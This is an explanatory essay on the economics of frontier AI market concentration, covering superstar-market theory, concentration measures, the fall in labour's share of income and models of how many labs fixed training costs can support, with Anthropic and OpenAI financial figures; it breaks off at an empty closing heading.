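# Will a few companies dominate frontier AI, and what would that mean for safety?

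## What is a superstar market?

In a superstar market, small differences in quality or cost produce very large differences in sales. The economist Sherwin Rosen set out the theory in "The Economics of Superstars" (1981) to explain the incomes of star performers. Economists later extended it to companies, and some link the rise of "superstar firms" to workers' shrinking share of income. The theory also bears on artificial intelligence, where a handful of companies build the most capable systems and spend enormous sums competing with one another. If theirs becomes a superstar market, one or two of them could end up with most of the sales. That would affect prices, and it might also affect how fast companies develop new systems, how much they spend on safety and how well governments can control them.

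The products in this market are frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The companies that train them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are commonly called labs. Training is the long and expensive computation that produces a model. Inference is running the finished model to answer requests, and business customers usually pay for it by the token, a fragment of a word. One firm can train a model and another can run it. Anthropic, for example, trains its Claude models and sells access to them both directly and through the big cloud companies (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025, *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*). Some developers release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone may download and run. More than 20 firms may sell inference on the same open-weight model.

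### Rosen's model

Rosen wanted to explain why top performers earn far more than second-rank performers, even though the difference in quality is often small. *Perfectly Competitive Superstars*, from the Minneapolis Fed, quotes his remark that "most consumers would have difficulty detecting more than minor differences" between them. His explanation has two parts. First, buyers do not treat several mediocre performances as a substitute for one good one. Second, one seller can serve many buyers at little extra cost. A singer, for example, can make a recording once and sell it to ten people or ten million.

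In a simplified version of Rosen's model, a listener pays a ticket price p and also gives up something worth s, mainly time. The value of s is the same however good the concert is. Listeners look for the lowest p + s per unit of quality z. Sellers of different quality can all find customers only if this ratio is the same for each of them. With v as that constant ratio, (p + s)/z = v, so p = vz − s.

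Suppose v is $10 and s is $8. A performer of quality 1.0 can charge $2, but a performer of quality 0.9 can charge only $1, because the listener gives up $8 of time either way. An 11 percent advantage in quality therefore doubles the price. Suppose also that the cost of adding one more listener rises in proportion to the audience, and that each performer adds listeners until that cost equals the ticket price. The better performer, who charges twice as much, then draws twice the audience and earns four times the revenue.

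The effect shrinks without the second condition. A brilliant surgeon can charge a great deal but has limited hours, and if both performers had audiences of fixed size, the better one would earn only twice as much. The effect nearly disappears if the first condition fails instead. If listeners placed no value on their time, a little more of the weaker performer would make up for the lower quality, the prices would be $10 and $9, and revenues would differ by only about 23 percent even if audiences could grow. Earnings rise faster than quality because revenue is price times audience, and quality raises both. The gap is larger when the cost of serving each extra customer rises more slowly.

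AI partly fits this description. One model can serve millions of customers, but each request uses computing power, so an extra answer costs more than an extra copy of a song. The other condition, that worse products are poor substitutes for better ones, holds only for some work. Ten wrong fixes for a software bug can't replace one right fix, especially if a person has to check all ten, but an adequate model is enough for many simpler jobs. Demirer and colleagues found that programmers mostly used models close to the frontier, while much weaker models dominated translation and role-play.

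Easy entry does not rule out a superstar outcome either. *The Economics of Builder Saturation in Digital Markets* (2026) applies Rosen's reasoning to digital products and argues that when customers' attention is the scarce input, many new entrants can leave a few products with an even more disproportionate share of demand. Demirer and colleagues found that the number of models on sale on one marketplace rose from 253 to 651 during 2025, but the number of models is poor evidence that demand is spread evenly among them.

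### How taste changes the result

Rosen's listeners agree about who is better. Buyers often don't. Anderson (2005), in *Product Differentiation*, separates vertical differentiation, where everyone ranks the products in the same order, from horizontal differentiation, where people rank them differently because their tastes or needs differ. Most real markets have some of both, and economists often describe them with the logit formula. Daniel McFadden, who developed it, explains the idea in Access Magazine: given a spread of tastes, the attributes of each option fix the point at which people switch, and so determine what fraction of them choose it. The formula is

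share of seller i = exp(vᵢ/m) / [exp(v₁/m) + exp(v₂/m) + … ]

where v is the value of a product to the average buyer, after subtracting its price, and m is the amount by which individual tastes vary around that average.

If three sellers charge the same price and have qualities of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.8, then with m = 0.1 the exponents are 10, 9 and 8. The exponentials are about 22,026, 8,103 and 2,981, and dividing each by their sum gives the first row below. The second row repeats the calculation with more varied tastes.

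| Taste variation | Quality 1.0 | Quality 0.9 | Quality 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| m = 0.1 | 67% | 24% | 9% |
| m = 0.5 | 40% | 33% | 27% |

Both rows use the same product qualities, but a product 25 percent better than the weakest one outsells it by more than seven to one in the first row and by about one and a half to one in the second. Bierlaire's *Derivation of the logit model* works out the extremes, using a scale parameter equal to 1/m. As taste variation falls to zero, the best product takes the whole market, and as it grows without limit, every seller gets an equal share regardless of quality.

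A seller can erase a rival's lead by cutting its price. If the second seller in the m = 0.1 market cuts its price enough to offset the 0.1 quality gap, the market shares become 47, 47 and 6 percent.

Nobody can calculate market share by using an AI benchmark score as v in this formula because, as Bierlaire points out, choices reveal only the ratio of value to taste variation, not each separately. Demirer and colleagues also warn that a rise from 20 to 21 on the index of model intelligence they use may be worth more or less to customers than a rise from 60 to 61.

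Blind comparisons avoid part of the problem because they measure preferences directly. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) looks at a leaderboard on which users saw answers from two models and picked the better one. Its rating formula is a logit with two options. In September 2024, the top model had about a 52 percent chance of beating the second and a 57 percent chance of beating the fifth. Those models are long obsolete, but the numbers show how small a quality lead can be on a single request. If customers chose again for every request, the top five would have had fairly similar market shares. But customers usually stay with a supplier for a while, so shares can be much more unequal.

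### Costs, concentration and contestability

A fixed cost, such as the cost of a training run, does not depend on how much a firm sells. The marginal cost is the cost of serving one more request. Average cost is the fixed cost divided by the number of units sold, plus the marginal cost (if that stays constant), so it falls as sales grow. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate of $130 million for the computing power that trained Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023. They also cite a 2024 price of $1 per 100,000 tokens for OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was probably close to cost. Both figures are out of date, but they illustrate the effect. A firm with these costs that sold 130 million batches of 100,000 tokens would have an average cost of $2 per batch. If it sold ten times as many, its average cost would be $1.10.

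Economists call a market a natural monopoly when one firm can serve all of it more cheaply than several could. Frontier AI could be one, because two labs that train equivalent models pay for training twice. But a second lab may build something different enough to be worth the expense, and a growing market can support more training runs.

The usual measure of concentration is the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), the sum of the squares of every firm's percentage market share. The US Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* (2024) gives the example of four firms with shares of 30, 30, 20 and 20 percent, which have an HHI of 2,600. A monopoly has an HHI of 10,000. American regulators generally call a market moderately concentrated between 1,000 and 1,800 and highly concentrated above that. The two logit markets above have HHIs of about 5,100 and 3,400, so both are highly concentrated.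 Any market with three sellers is, because even three equal shares give 3,333.

The index also depends on which companies are counted as one firm. Korinek and Vipra report that at the end of 2023 OpenAI had 39 percent of spending on generative AI and Microsoft had 30 percent. Microsoft's products ran on OpenAI's models, so the two could be counted as one supplier. They add about 2,400 points to the index if counted separately and nearly 4,800 if counted together.

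An HHI measures concentration at one point in time, and two further terms describe how a market might change. Tipping is a self-reinforcing shift of most customers to one firm. In a contestable market, the threat of entry or switching restrains even a dominant firm. The theory of contestability dates from Baumol's *Contestable Markets* (1982). *Contestable Markets, Trade, and Development*, by Baumol and Lee, describes the perfect case, in which entry and exit cost nothing. A monopolist who overcharged in such a market would attract a newcomer, who could undercut the monopolist, take the profit and leave.

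Frontier AI is far from that ideal, because a lab that fails cannot recover its training costs. Korinek and Vipra nonetheless call the market contestable for anyone "willing to spend the requisite sum". Their example is xAI, Elon Musk's lab, which reached third place on the leaderboard within 17 months of its founding. This is good evidence that a founder with exceptional access to money could enter the market in 2024. But the theory also requires the threat of entry to hold down a dominant lab's prices, and xAI's rise is weaker evidence of that.

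### Three causes of concentration

Superior quality, economies of scale and network effects can each lead to a few companies dominating a market. People often confuse these three causes. They can operate at once, but they have different effects on a challenger, such as a newcomer that offers a slightly better model than the market leader's at the same price.

If a company leads the market because its product is better, customers will switch when a newcomer offers a better one. In this kind of market, which is the kind Rosen describes, the leader has to keep offering the best product to hold its share.

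Economies of scale give the leader a cost advantage. Customers might be willing to switch, but a newcomer must match the leader's price while spreading its training costs over far fewer sales, so it loses money until it grows. The leader could therefore survive with a slightly worse product. Anderson notes that a larger market also gives firms reason to spend more on quality when quality depends on money they cannot recover. This mechanism is central to John Sutton's theory of market structure.

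With network effects, a product becomes more valuable to each user as others join. Customers may then stay with an established product even if they agree that a newcomer's is better, because each is waiting for the others to switch. Something similar may happen among artists. In *Stardom and Talent*, Adler (2005) disputes Rosen's view that stars are more talented than their rivals. Adler argues that people enjoy an artist more when they know more about the work and can discuss it with others, so they benefit from following whoever is already popular, and an artist can become a star by luck.

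Economists disagree about how far this applies to AI. *Concentrating Intelligence* argues that network effects are much weaker in AI than on social platforms, because one ChatGPT user gains little directly when another signs up. *Beyond Private or Public* (2025) instead treats language models as platforms that connect groups of users, and warns that the market could lock in an inferior technology, as in the well-known account of the QWERTY keyboard. *Concentrating Intelligence* has the better case for plain question-answering, since the lock-in argument relies on analogy with older platforms. It does not rule out tipping, though. Users are slow to switch, customer data can improve a model somewhat, and a lab with a better model can use it to write code and build the next one sooner.

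### Concentration is not the same as weak competition

Two firms can be enough for intense competition. If they sell identical products at the same constant marginal cost, each can take the whole market by slightly undercutting the other, so the price falls until it equals marginal cost. Economists call this Bertrand competition. If the two firms have equal shares, the market's HHI is 5,000.

In AI, OpenAI and Microsoft together had 69 percent of the market at the end of 2023, yet by September 2024 prices at the leading labs barely covered the cost of inference, according to Korinek and Vipra. A high share may also result from competition, when a firm has won its customers with a better product.

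However, low prices do not prove that competition will last. A lab that charges only marginal cost earns nothing towards training, so it must find other funding, differentiate its products or eventually leave the market. Korinek and Vipra note that many digital platforms made heavy losses for years before most competitors failed, leaving one or a few survivors with monopoly profits. So many companies had entered because each hoped to be a survivor.

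### What would count as evidence

The most direct evidence for a superstar outcome would be a lab that moves slightly ahead in quality, keeps its prices the same, and quickly gains a large share of sales across most kinds of work. The evidence would be stronger if cheaper models of similar quality failed to win those customers back. Demirer and colleagues found a hint of this. Open-weight models cost about 90 percent less than closed models of the same measured intelligence, yet consistently handled less than 30 percent of tokens. Closed models may have advantages that the intelligence measure doesn't capture, so the finding does not show that small quality differences explain their larger share.

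In the same data, some customers divide their work among labs by task, and some settle for models well below the frontier. Both patterns are evidence against a superstar market. No single model led in every use. New versions of Anthropic's Sonnet model took business mainly from older Sonnets and had little effect on other labs' sales, as one would expect if different customers preferred different labs.

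The evidence on multihoming, the use of several competing suppliers at once, is harder to interpret. The share of firms using more than one model rose from about 25 to 50 percent between mid-2023 and mid-2025, but most of those firms still concentrated over 90 percent of their usage in one model. These firms seem loyal to one model, but that would produce a superstar only if most of them chose the same one.

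Anthropic, Google and xAI each led in 2025 on OpenRouter, the marketplace that supplied most of the data. The lead probably changes faster there than among ordinary chatbot users, because OpenRouter makes switching unusually easy and its customers are disproportionately start-ups and programmers. Real turnover would be evidence against lasting dominance, but a superstar market can still have it. If buyers respond strongly to small differences and labs keep overtaking one another, the lead will change hands often and each leader will have a very large share while it lasts. Distinguishing this from a market of varied tastes requires looking at how large the leader's share becomes and how much of it remains once a rival has caught up.

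## What do superstar firms have to do with labour's falling share of income?

The labour share is the part of value added that goes to workers. Value added is a firm's sales minus its purchases from other firms. In the United States, the labour share stayed between 60 and 65 percent after the Second World War and began falling in 2001, according to a Federal Reserve speech reported in EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026). By the second quarter of 2026 it was down to 52.8 percent, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. The labour share has fallen in most other rich countries too.

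Economists have blamed the fall in labour's share of income on cheaper machinery, trade with China and weaker unions, among other things. Another explanation is that sales have moved towards "superstar" firms, which pay out unusually little of their value added in wages. Most of the evidence for this explanation comes from *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2020).

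### How the total can fall when no firm changes

Suppose an industry has two firms. Firm A pays 70 percent of its value added to workers and firm B pays 40 percent. If each has value added of $50 million, workers get $35 million from A and $20 million from B, which is 55 percent of the total. Now suppose customers move to B, so that A's value added falls to $20 million and B's rises to $80 million. Workers get $14 million from A and $32 million from B, or 46 percent of the total. The industry's labour share has fallen by 9 percentage points, although neither firm's has changed.

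Workers as a group are not necessarily worse off. If B's success had raised the industry's total value added to $130 million, their 46 percent share would be about $60 million, more than the $55 million they started with.

But why would the bigger firm have the lower labour share? In the model that Autor and colleagues use, a firm's labour share is

labour share = α/m

where α measures how much output responds to extra labour and m is the markup, the price divided by marginal cost. If α is 0.6, a firm with a markup of 1.2 has a labour share of 50 percent, and a firm with a markup of 1.5 has a labour share of 40 percent. More productive firms have lower costs, so they can undercut their rivals and still earn a higher markup. Large firms can also spread overhead staff, such as a head office, over more sales.

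In this model, tougher competition can reduce the overall labour share. When buyers become more sensitive to price and quality, every firm has to cut its markup, which raises its own labour share. But buyers also move to the most productive firms, where the labour share is lowest. The second effect is larger only if productivity is more unequal than in the Pareto distribution that economists usually assume. With an exact Pareto distribution, the two effects cancel out. Nobody can observe the underlying distribution directly, so it is impossible to tell from the theory alone which effect is larger.

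### What the census data show

Autor and colleagues used the US Economic Census, which surveys businesses every five years. Their data cover 676 industries in six sectors that account for about 80 percent of employment and GDP. The data run from 1982 to 2012, except for finance and for utilities and transport, where they start in 1992. Autor and colleagues had value-added data only for manufacturing, so they measured labour's share in the other sectors as payroll divided by sales.

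Concentration rose in most industries, and the labour share fell most in the industries where concentration rose most. In manufacturing, if the 20 largest firms in an industry gained an extra 10 percentage points of its sales over five years, the labour share typically fell by an extra 2.3 points. The relationship was negative in all six sectors, and almost twice as strong in high-tech industries as in the rest. It disappeared when concentration was measured by employees instead of sales, perhaps because superstar firms can sell a great deal with few workers.

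They then split the fall in manufacturing's labour share into four parts. The first is the change at the average surviving firm, counting small and large firms equally. The second comes from changes in the relative size of surviving firms, as in the example of A and B. The third and fourth come from firms closing and opening.

| Change in manufacturing labour share, 1982–2012 (percentage points) | Payroll only | Payroll and benefits |
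|---|---|---|
| Average surviving firm | −2.93 | −0.24 |
| Reallocation among surviving firms | −13.15 | −18.67 |
| Firms closing | −5.14 | −5.46 |
| Firms opening | +5.15 | +5.89 |
| Total | −16.07 | −18.48 |

By either measure, reallocation accounts for most of the fall. In retail, payroll as a share of sales rose by 4.4 points at the average surviving firm, but reallocation subtracted 5.4 points, and the sector's overall share fell slightly. The overall share rose a little in services and by more than 3 points in finance, where the data are poor.

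The method probably overstates reallocation because its average gives every firm equal weight, regardless of size. Suppose A and B keep 20 and 80 percent of value added, but B's labour share drops from 40 to 30 percent. The industry's labour share falls by 8 points, but the simple average falls by only 5. The method attributes the other 3 points to reallocation, although no sales moved between the firms. When Autor and colleagues used methods that give large firms more weight, they still found a large role for reallocation, but changes within the largest firms mattered more. So part of the fall came from large firms paying workers a smaller share of their value added.

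The split also doesn't show why sales moved. Autor and colleagues estimate that rising concentration can account for about half of the fall in payroll as a share of sales outside finance (0.97 of 1.86 percentage points). For manufacturing alone, they estimate by the same method that it accounts for only about a tenth of the fall over the full period and a third after 1997. They call all of these estimates "highly speculative", which seems right.

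### Other explanations

De Loecker, Eeckhout and Unger emphasise markups. Autor and colleagues cite their finding that the average markup of listed American companies, weighted by size, rose from 1.2 in 1980 to 1.6 in 2016. With α fixed at 0.6, that would cut the labour share from 50 to 37.5 percent. Autor and colleagues also found rising markups in manufacturing, but the median firm's markup was flat or falling, so the largest firms drove the increase. The markup and superstar accounts are therefore largely compatible, since they describe the same firms. The size of the rise is uncertain, because two methods applied to the same census data give increases of 17 and 50 percent. Some methods also use labour costs to calculate the markup, so they can't provide independent evidence about the labour share.

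Gutiérrez and Philippon blame weaker competition policy in the United States, arguing that dominant firms have high markups because regulators let them buy or block their rivals. Autor and colleagues doubt this for two main reasons. Industries that became more concentrated also had faster growth in productivity and patenting, and concentration rose in Europe, where competition authorities have been stricter. The European evidence is disputed. Döttling, Gutiérrez and Philippon found that concentration fell there, though they used a less complete database. In the United States, large companies have also become harder to displace. Of the 500 largest listed firms in 2015, 82 percent had been in the group five years earlier, compared with 66 percent for the 2000 group. A firm can win its position with a better product and then protect it by other means, so the productivity evidence doesn't show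 that today's leaders still owe their positions to better products.

Part of the fall may also come from how statisticians count intangible capital, such as software and research. Suppose a firm has value added of $100 million and pays $60 million in wages. If statisticians start counting $20 million of software the firm writes for its own use as output, value added rises to $120 million and the labour share drops from 60 to 50 percent, with no change in anyone's pay. Autor and colleagues cite work by Koh, Santaeulàlia-Llopis and Zheng, who found that the US labour share would have fallen little without this kind of accounting. They reply that the accounting can't explain why payroll fell relative to sales, or why concentration rose.

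Intangibles may still be part of the cause, because software has strong economies of scale. *Intangibles and Industry Concentration* (2026) links investment in software, data and innovation to rising concentration in the United States, Japan and 11 European countries between 2002 and 2017. This explanation looks the most relevant to AI, since a trained model is an intangible asset with a high fixed cost.

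National figures can also be a poor guide to the choices that customers have. Rossi-Hansberg, Sarte and Trachter found that concentration in the United States rose nationally while it fell in local markets. If a country has ten equal towns, each with one independent shop, the national HHI is 1,000 and the HHI in each town is 10,000. If a chain then opens in every town and takes half the sales, the national HHI rises to 2,750, but the HHI in each town falls to 5,000. The difference between national and local concentration matters a great deal for shops and restaurants, but much less for AI models, which labs sell over the internet.

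### Young industries

Frontier AI is younger than most of the census industries, which were decades old. *The Life-cycle of Concentrated Industries* (Beraja and Buera, 2025) models how an industry changes as it ages. In the model, small firms enter with high costs, and each has a random chance of an innovation that lets it produce cheaply at scale. Once a few succeed, most of the others leave. American carmaking went through about two decades of intense entry, then a shakeout, and was concentrated by the Second World War. If the cost advantage from innovation is very large, firms enter mainly for the chance to win most of the market later.

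Beraja and Buera conclude that governments can often wait to intervene in such industries, provided they commit to restoring competition if concentration becomes excessive. The promise of later support encourages firms to enter now. To see where this applies, they compared firm sizes in 155 digital and AI industries. In the median industry, a firm at the 90th percentile of size was about 40 times as large as one at the 10th. The ratio for carmakers was 33 when their number peaked, so they argue that governments can wait longer than they could have with cars.

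The comparison is rough because it uses cars sold for one industry and broad bands of headcount for the others, with every firm from 251 to 10,000 employees in the same band. The advice also depends on a government keeping an expensive promise to subsidise small firms. In the model, such a subsidy can restore competition, but for frontier AI it might mean paying for several training runs. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets*, a June 2026 policy brief, focuses more on the risk of delay and warns that late action could let concentration become entrenched.

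### The labour share inside an AI lab

An AI lab could become a superstar firm without having a low labour share, at least at first. For example, a hypothetical lab might earn $10 billion in revenue, rent $6 billion of computing power from a cloud company and pay $2 billion in wages. Its value added would be $4 billion, so its labour share would be 50 percent.

If the lab owned its data centres and bought only $1 billion of electricity and other supplies, its value added would be $9 billion and its labour share 22 percent. The chips would then be the lab's own capital, so their cost would no longer be subtracted from value added. If it instead rented $9 billion of computing, its value added would be only $1 billion and its labour share 200 percent, with investors covering the loss. Statisticians might also count a training run as investment, which would raise value added again.

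Revenue per employee is $2 million and average pay is $400,000 in all three cases. Revenue per employee therefore can't stand in for the labour share, because it leaves out both what workers earn and what the firm buys from others. Comparisons between ordinary industries have the same problem. In the data Autor and colleagues used, payroll averaged 5 percent of sales in wholesale trade and 36 percent in services, but wholesalers spend much of their revenue on the goods they resell.

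Calculating a real lab's labour share requires its payroll and its spending on outside suppliers, but the usual headline figures are revenue and headcount. Even a correct labour share might be a poor guide to the lab's long-run position. Autor and colleagues found that new manufacturers tended to have high labour shares, presumably because they kept prices low to win customers, and a lab that is still losing money may have a high share too. Much of a lab's revenue also goes to cloud companies and chipmakers, so a superstar effect could show up in their accounts first.

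### The labour share in industries that use AI

Far more people work in the industries that buy AI than in the labs. Suppose a firm has $100 million in sales, pays $60 million in wages and buys nothing from other firms. It then uses AI to replace work that cost $20 million. If the AI costs $5 million, the firm's value added is $95 million and its labour share falls from 60 to 42 percent. If a dominant lab charges $18 million for the same service, value added is $82 million and the labour share is 49 percent. Workers lose $20 million in wages either way, and the higher price moves profit from the customer to the lab. Market power among labs could therefore raise the measured labour share in other industries without raising wages.

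In the model in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), more AI lowers labour's share of income across the economy when AI and workers are easy to substitute for each other. Under the paper's main assumptions, 10 percent more AI cuts the labour share by about 1 percent (roughly half a percentage point), yet wages rise because output grows faster than the share shrinks. In *Resolving the automation paradox*, Autor and Kausik (2026) estimate that the falling labour share itself accounted for 16 percent of American real wage growth between 1954 and 2019. But they assume a competitive economy, so their result may not hold where dominant firms raise their markups.

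Recent American figures show a large fall in labour's share of income, but they can't isolate the effect of AI. A chart in Phillips (2026), *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, shows the share falling from 66.2 percent in late 1960 to 53.7 percent in early 2026, and most of that fall came before modern AI. Revisions also make short-run changes hard to measure. *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026) gives 54.1 percent for the same early-2026 quarter, a difference of 0.4 points, which is nearly half the drop that Phillips's figure implies for the following quarter. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports a lower number, but it measures pay and benefits against gross domestic income, so it doesn't continue the same series.

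Even by comparing industries, AI's effect on the labour share would be hard to separate from that of older digital technology, because the same sectors tend to use both. *Execution and Evaluation* (2026) finds a correlation of 0.92 across sectors between the share of firms using AI and the use of cloud computing. Firms that use AI are also larger on average. The Census Bureau found that 18 percent of firms used AI around the end of 2025, and that these firms had 32 percent of employment.

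Data on individual firms are more promising. *Competition in the age of AI* (Calligaris and colleagues, 2026), an OECD study, found no significant link between the use of non-generative AI and increases in market power. Markups did grow faster with AI patenting, particularly in information and communication technology, where firms sell AI as a product. This is consistent with AI developers gaining market power while firms that only use AI do not, but the results are correlations, and patents are an imperfect guide to who leads in frontier models. The results also cover only markups, which are one of the two terms in the formula for the labour share. If AI takes over tasks from people, α falls, and the labour share can fall even in an industry where no firm has market power.

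## Do the costs of frontier AI leave room for only a few firms?

A lab pays for research and training before it can sell a model, and it can't get that money back if the model fails. When these costs are large compared with what customers spend, only a few labs can cover them. Korinek and Vipra set out this argument in detail in 2024. Anthropic has since published its accounts in order to sell shares to the public, so we can now compare parts of the argument with a real lab's figures.

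### Computing power, data and talent

Korinek and Vipra describe three kinds of cost. Pre-training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text and other data, is a fixed cost. Fine-tuning, which adapts the model to a particular use, is a smaller fixed cost for each use. Inference is a variable cost, which they describe as low. These costs give a lab economies of scale. The lab also has economies of scope, because the same pre-trained model can edit prose, plan holidays and check code, which makes each extra product far cheaper than the first.

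Pre-training is expensive mainly because of computing power. Over 15 years, labs increased the computing power used to train leading models about 4.1-fold a year, and their spending on it grew about 3.1-fold a year. Gemini Ultra's training took $130 million of computing in 2023. If spending kept growing at that rate, training a leading model in 2030 would take about $350 billion of computing. Korinek and Vipra mention trillion-dollar models by the end of the decade, which would require faster growth than their own rate implies, but they also warn that training costs can't outgrow the economy forever.

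They expected labs to run short of good public text, and cited a finding that 79 percent of American news sites block OpenAI's crawlers, the programs that collect web pages. Scarcer public text favours companies with large private data collections. A lab can generate artificial training data instead, but that takes computing power, so it replaces one fixed cost with another.

Skilled researchers are also scarce and take years to train. They prefer to work where they will have plenty of computing power and strong colleagues, so a newcomer has to pay extra to hire them from the leading labs. The leading labs may then have to raise pay to keep their staff, which makes it more expensive for every firm to stay in the market.

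Korinek and Vipra conclude that the number of labs a market of a given size can support is falling fast. But the market is growing too, and they say it is unclear whether labs' required investment or expected profits will grow faster.

### RAND's conditions for a natural monopoly

*Evaluating Natural Monopoly Conditions in the AI Foundation Model Market*, a 2024 report by Jon Schmid, Tobias Sytsma and Anton Shenk for the research organisation RAND, uses five criteria: a homogeneous product, economies of scale, economies of scope, sunk costs and network effects.

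Frontier AI only partly meets the conditions that would limit a market to a few firms. Training creates economies of scale and scope, and money spent on a failed training run can't be recovered, although another firm could still use the chips. Models are less interchangeable than the theory requires, since customers prefer different models for different work. Network effects are much weaker than on social media.

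The formal test of a natural monopoly is whether costs are "subadditive". If C(Q) is the cost of producing a quantity Q, then for any way of dividing the output between two firms,

C(Q₁ + Q₂) < C(Q₁) + C(Q₂).

This test is easy to pass. If every lab pays F for training and a constant amount for each request, one lab can always serve the market more cheaply than two, because the second lab would have to pay F again. This holds whether F is 1 percent of the industry's sales or 90 percent. In *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, a *Minnesota Law Review* essay, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that the deciding factor is the size of fixed costs relative to demand. With a few assumptions, we can use this ratio to calculate how many firms the market can support.

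### How many labs can cover their costs?

In Cournot competition, each firm chooses how much to supply, taking its rivals' supply as given, and the price settles at the level where customers buy everything supplied. This model is a reasonable starting point for AI because labs reserve much of their computing capacity long before they use it.

Suppose that customers spend a constant total S whatever the price, and that N identical firms supply a total quantity Q. The price is p = S/Q. A firm that supplies one more unit earns p on it, but also slightly lowers the price of everything else it sells. The net gain is p(1 − 1/N). Each firm expands until this equals its marginal cost c, so

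p − c = p/N.

Each firm therefore has a fraction 1/N of its revenue left after paying for inference. Its revenue is S/N, so it has S/N² to put towards its fixed cost F. New firms enter until this only just covers F, which gives

N = √(S/F).

| Customers' annual spending (S) | Annual fixed cost per lab (F) | Number of labs (N) | Margin over marginal cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $4 billion | 5 | 20% |
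| $1,000 billion | $4 billion | about 16 | 6% |
| $1,000 billion | $40 billion | 5 | 20% |

In the first row, each lab sells $20 billion of AI and spends $16 billion serving customers. The remaining $4 billion exactly covers its fixed cost. When customers spend ten times as much and the fixed cost stays the same, the number of labs only triples, because each new lab also lowers the margin.

The result depends heavily on how labs compete. If customers' tastes varied so much that every lab could keep a 20 percent margin regardless of how many rivals it had, the market in the second row would support 50 labs. If two labs with identical products competed only on price (Bertrand competition), they could never both recover F, and only one would survive.

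### When fixed costs grow with the market

In *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991), John Sutton explained why some industries remain concentrated even as they grow. When technology sets the fixed cost, such as the price of the smallest efficient factory, more firms can enter as the market grows (second row of the table). In other industries, firms choose how much to spend on research or advertising. A better product wins more sales in a larger market, so each firm has reason to spend more on quality, and its rivals have to keep up. Sutton called this spending an endogenous sunk cost. If it rises as fast as the market, the number of firms stays the same (third row).

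A simple version of the model shows where the limit comes from. Suppose that buyers choose whichever product offers the most quality per dollar, and that raising quality by 1 percent raises the fixed cost by β percent. Each firm improves its product until a little more quality would cost as much as it brings in. Combining that condition with S/N² = F gives

N + 1/N = 2 + β/2.

The number of firms the market can support does not depend on its size. If doubling quality multiplies the fixed cost by 100, β is about 6.6 and there is room for about five firms, whether customers spend $100 billion or $1 trillion. If the fixed cost rises only 10 times, there is room for about three. If it rises 1,000 times, there is room for about seven, because firms stop competing on quality sooner when improvement is more expensive.

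Goldstein and Salib write that doubling an AI model's performance takes several orders of magnitude more computing power. In Sutton's model, that would leave room for perhaps five to ten labs. But nobody knows the right β for AI, because an AI model that performs twice as well on a technical measure may be worth much more or much less than twice as much to customers. Whatever β is, Sutton's theory limits the number of firms without implying that only one will survive.

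### What frontier labs spend

Estimates of the fixed cost vary widely depending on what they include. Goldstein and Salib cite about $100 million for training OpenAI's GPT-4 and speculation of about $1 billion for GPT-5. Korinek and Vipra point out that such figures usually leave out the trial runs before the final one. *Private Company Research Note* cites a leaked figure of $4.1 billion for all of Anthropic's training in 2025.

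Goldstein and Salib compare the $1 billion cost of GPT-5 with OpenAI's expected 2025 revenue of more than $13 billion, and conclude that fixed costs do not keep competitors out. Even if OpenAI's customers were the entire market, so that S = $13 billion, there would be room for three labs under the Cournot formula with F = $1 billion. With F = $10 billion, there would be room for only one.

OpenAI's accounts suggest that the higher figure may be closer. *Anthropic, Adding It Up* (capefearadvisors) gives figures from a leaked audited statement that the Financial Times verified. OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion in 2025 and costs of $34 billion, close to half of which went to Microsoft, its largest supplier of computing power. The operating loss was $20.92 billion. Goldstein and Salib say that losses like this probably come mostly from investment in research and growth. They may be right,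 but the research spending is still part of F if a lab has to repeat it every year to stay at the frontier. *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts* (Azhar, 2026) reports that more than 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue comes from models that are six months old or less. A lab that stopped training new models would probably lose most of its sales quickly.

Anthropic's figures are more recent. The company filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which contains the prospectus for its share sale, on October 26 and amended it on November 2 to add third-quarter figures.

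| Anthropic in 2026 ($ billion) | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4.7 | 11.6 | 17.0 |
| Computing and infrastructure | 3.4 | 5.6 | 9.9 |
| Revenue per dollar of computing | $1.40 | $2.08 | $1.72 |
| Operating income | −1.7 | 1.0 | −0.6 |
| Operating margin | −35% | 8% | −3% |

*Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026), published in Fortune, gives Anthropic's second-quarter revenue as $11.6 billion and its computing costs as $5.6 billion. The revenue agrees with the $11,555 million in the amended filing, which Rijo (2026) quotes in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, along with third-quarter revenue of $16,956 million. The third-quarter computing cost comes from *Anthropic*, a profile by the investment research firm Sacra. The first-quarter costs and operating loss were calculated by subtraction from totals for longer periods.

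Anthropic also reported a net loss of $104 billion for the nine months. About $94 billion of this came from changes in the value of convertible notes and similar financing, mostly because the company had become more valuable. The net loss is therefore a poor measure of the cost of AI.

Anthropic attributed its third-quarter operating loss mainly to $5.0 billion of computing power rented at short notice and $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching donations. Excluding the donation charges and share-based pay, its operating margin was 15 percent, down from 19 percent in the second quarter, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026).

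OpenAI's figures are for 2025, when Anthropic was also losing heavily. Dina (2026), in *'We must pay Google the difference'*, reports that Anthropic lost $42 billion that year, of which $34 billion was an accounting charge. The remaining $8 billion or so is about $1.70 for each dollar of revenue, close to OpenAI's operating loss of $1.60 per dollar. By the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's operating loss was 3 cents per dollar. OpenAI's 2025 accounts are therefore weak evidence about a frontier lab's finances now.

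### Are fixed costs keeping up with the market?

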